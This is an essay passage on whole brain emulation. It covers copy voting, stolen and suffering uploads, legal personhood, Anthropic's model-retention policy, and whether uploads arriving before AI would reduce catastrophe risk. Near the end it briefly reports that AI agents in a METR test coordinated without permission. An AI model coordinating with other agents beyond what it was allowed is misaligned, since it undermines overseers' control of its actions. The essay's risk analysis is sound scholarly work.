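*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique written for Arb Research, argues that Shulman and Bostrom confuse individual with collective outweighing. Shulman and Bostrom list fast reproduction among the ways to become a super-beneficiary, but large numbers don't make anyone more efficient at turning resources into well-being. Suppose $1,000 produces one unit of well-being for a human and one for a copy of Ruth. A million Ruths with $1,000 each would have a million units in total, but that would be no reason to give the next $1,000 to a Ruth instead of a human. The critic allows that the passage may just be in the wrong part of the paper. The objection defeats one argument for favouring digital minds, but the basic-income problem remains because it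 comes from numbers alone.

The critic also denies that fairness requires equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits, and few people think this discriminates against everyone else, so a state could pay humans more because they need more. In the example, if a human needs $10,000 and a digital mind $100, keeping everyone alive costs $199 billion out of a budget of $200 billion. But another 10 million digital minds, an increase of about 1%, would use up the rest. Payments according to need would therefore delay a shortfall only briefly, and they wouldn't remove the pressure to limit copying.

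The critic also complains that Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence that digital minds will be cheap to keep. At the rents estimated earlier, running Ruth's upload for an hour would cost more than a year of one human's basic income, so any cost advantage depends entirely on future hardware. The critic doubts, too, that a life would be better without boredom. A mind that never tired of one pleasure might do nothing else, and some philosophers think a good life needs a balance of different goods.

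People could avoid the problem by not creating super-beneficiaries. Some philosophers hold that we should make people happy but have no duty to create happy people, so nobody would be obliged to create such minds. Shulman and Bostrom answer that a strict version of this view would also remove any reason to protect future generations from climate change. The critic replies that someone can think creating happy people is neutral without accepting the strict version. That seems right, but it doesn't resolve the problem if somebody creates the minds anyway.

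Shulman and Bostrom also consider designing digital minds to support human property and privileges. They defend this by arguing that a programmer has to give a new mind some preferences, and that a well-designed mind need not have hidden wishes that conflict with them. Neither argument applies to uploads, because the programmers could leave Ruth as the scan recorded her, and any loyalty they added would compete with what she already cared about.

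### A million votes by election day

Suppose Tom, an upload, is running for office and is losing by 4.8 million votes to 5.2 million. If he and each of his copies make one new copy a day, there will be more than a million Toms after 20 days, and their votes would give him a win of about 5.8 million to 5.2 million. If an upload's hardware costs $5,000 a year, running a million copies for the hour they need to vote costs about $570,000. Tom could delete them that evening. If the law required him to keep them running, he would have to pay $5 billion a year, so protecting copies from deletion would also help protect elections.

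Bostrom and Shulman conclude that if a society can mass-produce supporters for any cause, it must either change "one person, one vote" or regulate the creation of minds. To see which rules would be fair, they ask which ones people would accept for humans. If anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, governments would surely limit births.

A rule that made Tom share his one vote with his copies would restore the original result. But ten years later, a million people with separate lives would still have one vote between them. Each copy's share could grow with age, but the law would have to count calendar years, because a copy running at 1,000 times normal speed lives through 18 years in less than a week. The rule also wouldn't cover a million supporters that a company designs from scratch, since they have no original to share a vote with.

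A quota on new minds would stop both Tom and the company if officials could enforce it, but they would need to know what was running on privately owned computers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that copies made in an illegal mass replication might have to accept less political power than similar minds, to remove the incentive to make them. This would punish the copies for their maker's crime, although Tom's copies would remember planning it.

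Governments could also require anyone who creates a mind to post a bond large enough to meet its needs. At a 5% return, $100,000 would pay for $5,000 of hardware a year indefinitely, so Tom would need $100 billion. A rich state could still afford that, and the price would fall with the cost of hardware, so bonds are a weak defence for elections. They would do more for the copies than the other rules, because a copy with her own income could turn down a job that ended in her deletion. Divided votes would protect elections better, so a government might want both rules, plus a quota for minds that have no original.

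### Stolen minds

A thief who copies Ruth's file leaves the original in place, so she may never learn that anything has happened. Hanson warned in 1994 that pirates who stole a single copy of an upload might secretly make millions more and torture them into slave labour, and that the torture would leave no physical evidence. He expected uploads to be somewhat paranoid about this. They might prefer bodies with skulls that destroy their contents if anyone breaks in, and avoid travelling as data without strong encryption.

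Bostrom and Shulman say that software piracy could amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. They want something like child protection services for digital minds, with the power to inspect private computers. They also worry about "mind crime", in which a large digital mind creates conscious beings in its thoughts and abuses them. For example, a digital actor could acceptably play a grieving widow, but not if the performance produced a widow who really grieved. To prevent this, the authorities might have to monitor private thought, and it is hard to see how they could do so without becoming dangerous themselves.

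If the police recovered a million stolen Ruths, they couldn't destroy them as they would counterfeit goods, and running them all would cost $5 billion a year. Restoring each one to the moment before the theft would only produce another copy of the Ruth who stayed at home, so for the stolen copies it would be the same as deletion. On Parfit's view, restoration would spare them the memory of what happened but also erase whatever else they had become since. On the deprivation account, it would be a million deaths. The police could cheaply pause the copies while deciding what to do, but they should ask the copies before pausing them.

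### Emulations that suffer

The first emulations to suffer may be of animals. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy, under which people should assume that an emulated animal could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. According to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he argues that if pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, pinching an emulated mouse's tail involves the same cruel impulse. That impulse would count against the person even if the emulation felt nothing.

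The principle is harder to apply to a partial model. Eon's simulated fly has most of a fly's neurons but no hunger, hormones or learning, so it's unclear which of a fly's mental properties it might share. Caution can take little effort, though. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg suggested giving virtual mice virtual painkillers. The operator could turn down the model's pain signals directly, without a drug's side effects, except in experiments that study pain.

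Flawed human emulations are a worse prospect. Hanson expected that models that got details such as hormones wrong would probably go mad or attempt suicide. Ruth can agree to the scan, but she can't speak for a damaged person who wakes up with different needs. Gizmodo adds that such minds would experience their own deficits and have no one to represent them on an ethics committee. If an emulation is in distress, the best first response is probably to pause it, because that stops the suffering at once and, unlike deletion, leaves a chance of repair.

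A strategy called Access Monitor Prevent aims to prevent digital suffering. Engineers would create an advanced digital mind only if they could in principle turn a normal human brain into it through small replacements that preserved the brain's organisation. If Chalmers's argument about switching between a neuron circuit and its silicon backup is sound, such a mind feels what a human with the same organisation would feel. The engineers could then monitor its internal states and prevent those that accompany suffering in people. The strategy favours emulation over other kinds of AI. It would offer little to someone who rejects Chalmers's argument, and it helps least with failed emulations. Their organisation doesn't match a healthy brain's, so the strategy would forbid creating them, but engineers may not know that an emulation has failed until it is running.

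*Sims and Vulnerability* argues that protecting emulations depends more on designing institutions than on individual ethics. The minds that most need protection couldn't leave, complain or call a lawyer, so a researcher's good intentions would be a weak safeguard.

### No standing in law

No country's law treats an emulation as a person. A file containing Ruth's mind would be property, and someone who copied it might face charges of hacking or copyright infringement, but not kidnapping. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying legal personhood to artificial intelligence, and nobody knows whether a court would apply them to an upload. Laws on animal experiments generally cover living animals, so they wouldn't protect an emulated mouse.

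Legal recognition would bring duties as well as rights. If one copy of Ruth forged a tax return, a court would have to decide which other copies shared the blame. Bostrom and Shulman think closely related copies might share some rights and responsibilities, since two recent copies can be more alike than one person is at 20 and at 60. A court might sensibly ask which copies remember planning the crime. Prison or deletion wouldn't deter copies who were willing to die for their group, so the penalty might have to set back the group's aims or punish whoever made the copies.

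Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, already has a policy on deleting models. In November 2025 it committed to keep the weights (the connection strengths a model learns in training) of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences it expressed, without promising to act on them. Its reasons included the value of old models to users and researchers and the possibility that models have welfare. In January 2026 it restated the commitment with an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal requirement.

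Every conversation with a model starts from its weights, so keeping them is like keeping Ruth's Monday snapshot while deleting everything her copies did that week. Bostrom and Shulman would prefer developers to store the final state of every run of their most advanced systems, and think it might be reasonable to spend about 0.1% of the running budget on storage. Anthropic has also promised only to store the models, not to restart them, which makes a retired model more like a copy paused with no date for waking. If the company failed, whoever took over its disks would decide whether to keep the files.

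## Would it matter if artificial minds came first?

Hanson's economy and Shulman's superorganisms are both scenarios in which uploads arrive while humans still do most of the world's thinking. As of late 2026, that looks unlikely. If artificial intelligence (AI) comes first, people who hope to survive by uploading may lose little, but those who hoped uploads would make AI safer may lose their main reason for wanting them.

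### Why uploads might be safer

Nobody knows how to write down everything people care about and build it into a machine. An accurate emulation of a person would care about what that person cares about without anyone having to write it down. If it ran fast, it could also spend years designing a safe AI while only months passed outside. Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Shulman, presented emulation as an unstable stage that might still help people build safe AI.

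Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* that whether human motives are reassuring depends on one's view of human nature. An upload might not keep those motives. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points out that antidepressants, stress and lack of sleep change how people learn and feel. If modellers got the rules for how synapses change slightly wrong, the upload might behave like someone on long-term medication or, in a worse case, be effectively drunk or insane.

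Even an accurate upload would face a situation no human has faced. The forum post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes the uploaded person as very powerful and cut off from humanity, and warns that they might damage their own values while trying to become more intelligent. A commenter adds that very unequal societies have rarely treated their weaker members well.

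Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that brain emulation would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, because computers would be slower and its effects more gradual. By the memo's estimates, an upload needs about 20,000 H100 chips, and the world will have the equivalent of 40 million at the end of 2026, enough to run about 2,000 uploads. If computing became a thousand times cheaper before anyone learned to emulate a brain, the first success could lead to two million uploads almost at once.

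Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, with less confidence, scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, so that more emulations exist at the start, which would presumably spread power among more people. If computers are secure enough for owners to keep control of them, emulation looks comparatively safe, and Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open research. If computing time is easy to steal, emulation could destabilise relations between states, and openness might make things worse. A government that expected a rival to steal a snapshot of its best engineer would have a strong reason to use the snapshot first.

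### Two transitions instead of one

Bostrom's main objection is that uploads wouldn't remove the danger from AI. After the transition to emulation, the world would still face a second one, to more powerful artificial minds. Let *a* be the risk of catastrophe if AI arrives directly, *e* the risk from emulation, and *b* the risk that remains when AI arrives later in a world of uploads. Uploads first is the safer order only if

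(1 − *e*) × (1 − *b*) > 1 − *a*

Suppose AI would carry a 20% risk if it came without emulation first, and emulation adds a 5% risk. Developing emulation first would then lower the total risk only if uploads reduced the risk from AI to below about 16%.

A push for brain emulation might also fail to produce an emulation. Bostrom worries that it would instead produce neuromorphic AI, which imitates parts of the brain's organisation without copying any brain faithfully. If that happened half the time and carried a 30% risk, uploads would have to reduce the later risk from AI to about 5% for the push to be worthwhile. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how much an uploads-first strategy has to achieve.

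Bostrom also disagrees with Eckersley and Sandberg about speed. He thinks it may be better for superintelligence to arrive later because researchers would have more time to learn how to control it, so if emulation were certain to come before AI, hurrying it would be a mistake. He allows that uploads might take over more slowly than AI, since they use computing power less efficiently. *Superintelligence 27 pathways and enablers*, a reading-group guide to his book, questions this because emulation might improve abruptly. A brain model missing one essential part may be useless, and adding that part could suddenly make it able to do a worker's job.

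According to the reader's notes *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought AI would probably succeed before emulation even if emulation advanced quickly, because partial emulations would help AI developers. AI has since advanced much further than emulation, with little help from it.

### Does brain research leak into AI?

The author of the forum post turns Bostrom's worry into a case against emulation research in general. A finished human emulation, the author agrees, would be very helpful and might save humanity from hostile AI. The harm would come earlier:

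1. Some parts of the brain are much harder to measure and model than others, so researchers will approach a whole emulation gradually.
2. They will have partial emulations long before a complete one. Even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count.
3. A partial emulation can contain some of what makes human brains powerful without everything that makes people humane.
4. AI developers will take the useful parts and train them into something more capable and less human.

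On this view, solving between 5% and 95% of the problem does harm, and a project that makes progress will most likely stop somewhere in that range. A project might avoid this by publishing nothing until it had finished, but the author doubts that anyone could keep the results of such a large project from leaking for that long. Using machine learning to fill gaps in the data would add to the danger. The result might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then drift as its inhuman learning rules took effect.

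So far there is little evidence for the last step, in which AI developers make good use of brain research. An appendix to the memo, which its author produced with an AI model, classifies 20 major advances in deep learning by how much they drew on neuroscience. Only two drew on it strongly, both before 1990, and 13 did not draw on it at all. The appendix estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, from Carboncopies, an organisation that Randal Koene founded, reports that Koene and Sandberg also expected emulation research to be of little help to AI. Researchers might copy a brain without learning how its algorithms work.

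This history is a weak test, however, because nobody has yet made a partial emulation worth copying. The replies to the post suggest that it is better to judge the risk by what each project would reveal. One commenter argues that a connectome mostly records what an animal has learned and shows little about how it learns, which is what AI developers would want to know. The commenter would like to map the brain regions behind innate drives such as compassion, in the hope of building AI with similar drives. Those regions contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and researchers characterise about ten a year, so the work would take centuries at the present rate.

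Another commenter says leaks hardly matter, since AI companies are making rapid progress anyway. The post's author replies that the plan to save the world with uploads assumes a human mind can do something decisive that AI can't. A successful project would have put that ability into a computer before it had a complete and trustworthy person, and others could take the ability. The reply is good, but it also means that the threat shrinks as AI improves, because developers who can reproduce more human abilities by themselves could gain less from a partial emulation. An upload could also do less to protect anyone.

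### How far ahead is AI?

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4, a model from 2023, at 3.5 minutes. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the most its tasks can reliably measure. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic wrote that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure is less reliable than an outside test would be.

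Emulation has nothing comparable. The best worm model can't learn and doesn't copy any particular worm. Saad (2025), in *Analytic Philosophy*, says progress towards detailed human emulations has been modest and that they may be decades away.

The memo estimates that scanning one human brain with current electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion. Expansion microscopy might reduce this to 16,000 microscope-years and $4 billion if engineers could combine the resolution of one existing system with the speed of another.

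The cost of turning the scan into a working model is harder to estimate. The equations for how a neuron responds over a few seconds are fairly well established, but the rules by which it changes over hours and days are not. Researchers could learn those rules by growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and measuring the results, but nobody knows how many measurements they would need. A million would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion.

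The finished upload would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run, close to the range worked out earlier for simple model neurons. A senior knowledge worker costs about $200 an hour. The upload could reach about five times normal speed, but the same chips could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. The memo concludes that uploads could help with AI risk only if governments stopped AI development long enough for someone to build them. It estimates about a 1% chance that uploads would be useful and such a halt would be possible, both together.

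This case depends mainly on artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving first. The memo's author expects it within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. In the Asimov Press essay, Max Schons gave the late 2040s as an optimistic date for the first human emulation, which is only slightly later than the slow end of that range, around 2046. His date assumes success with a much smaller brain, and he thought human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. The memo's author reads Schons's forecast as describing a generic brain with fixed synapses, which would be very different from Ruth. The neuroscientists surveyed in 2025 gave a median date of around 2125. Uploads could come first on that schedule only if AI progress stalled, or governments held it back, for about a century.

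The memo's doubts about trusting uploads are less convincing. Its author argues that developers can see more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and will have worked harder to align it with human aims. But an upload's operators could also read every number in its model. The better reason for caution is that they might not know whether those numbers still described the volunteer they had scanned.

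### What this does to Hanson's assumption

Hanson compares emulation to moving old software to a new machine, which programmers can do without understanding the software. This was a strong argument for emulation when the alternative was to design intelligence by hand. But developers of machine-learning systems don't need to understand intelligence in detail either, because they use training to find the system's settings. Emulation has therefore lost much of this advantage.

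Uploads could still arrive before AI, as Hanson assumed, but that would now take a long halt in AI progress or a major surprise in neuroscience. His wage argument doesn't depend on uploads coming first. If AI can do a tax lawyer's job for less than it costs to run Ruth's upload, AI will set the price of that work and undercut her along with other workers. His predictions about clans, friendship and retirement are more likely to fail if AI comes first, because they describe workers with human minds.

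### What needs a human original?

| Consequence | Does it require scanning a person? |
|---|---|
| A particular person might survive death | Yes |
| The worker starts with human motives and memories | Yes |
| Someone can agree to the copying beforehand | Yes, as Ruth could |
| One course of training serves any number of copies | No |
| An operator can pause, save and restore a worker | No |
| The worker can move to better hardware | No |
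| Competition pushes pay towards the cost of hardware | No |
| Copies work together for a shared goal | No, though copying alone doesn't guarantee it |

Today's AI systems already illustrate most of the lower half of the table. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps. An operator can copy an agent by loading the same weights onto more chips. The operator can also save the weights and a record of what the agent has read and done, stop the agent, and resume it days later, as long as the files it was using haven't changed. The same weights can also run on newer chips.

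In September 2026 Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform. At the memo's central estimate, 30,000 uploads would need 600 million H100s, 15 times the memo's forecast for the world's total at the end of the year. So a large workforce of copies already exists, at a scale that uploads couldn't approach on current hardware. These workers can also cause some of the problems that writers expected from uploads. In August 2026 METR reported that agents in one test had coordinated without permission.

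Neither report shows that the agents have minds. The first counts running programs, but a bank might run as many copies of its fraud-detection software. The second describes behaviour, but programs can exchange messages and divide up work without experiencing anything. A functionalist would ask whether the agents' internal organisation is the kind that produces experience, and neither report examined that. Ruth's upload would at least be copied from the brain of a conscious person. The agents have no such original, so copying them can have economic consequences while nobody knows whether deleting a copy harms anyone.

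### Uploads that follow AI

Advanced AI might also speed up the development of uploading. It could take over proofreading brain maps, choose better experiments and write more efficient simulations. The memo estimates that, with such help, learning the rules by which neurons change would take 3 to 12 months, testing the method on mice another 2 to 4, and scanning a human brain 2 to 4 more. Its summary says uploads might come several years after AGI, but its detailed estimate is shorter, at about six months if everything works the first time and easily more than 12 otherwise. The fastest version would need about $10 billion of equipment.

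Intelligence alone couldn't remove these delays. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature, and preparing a brain for scanning takes several weeks. To check whether an upload's personality stayed stable over a year of experience, researchers would have to simulate the whole year, which would take about ten weeks at five times normal speed. A cautious team might also test the method on monkeys before scanning a person.

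Employers would have little reason to pay for this if AI already did the work more cheaply. The demand would come from people who wanted to go on living, including some whose brains were already in storage. In the replies to the forum post, a commenter interested in emulation mainly as a way to revive preserved people expects this to happen after the most serious AI transitions, if humanity survives them. Ruth's upload might then wake with her memories and her knowledge of tax law but no way to earn enough to pay for the computer running her. She would need savings, or support from whoever controlled the AI systems that had taken her job.
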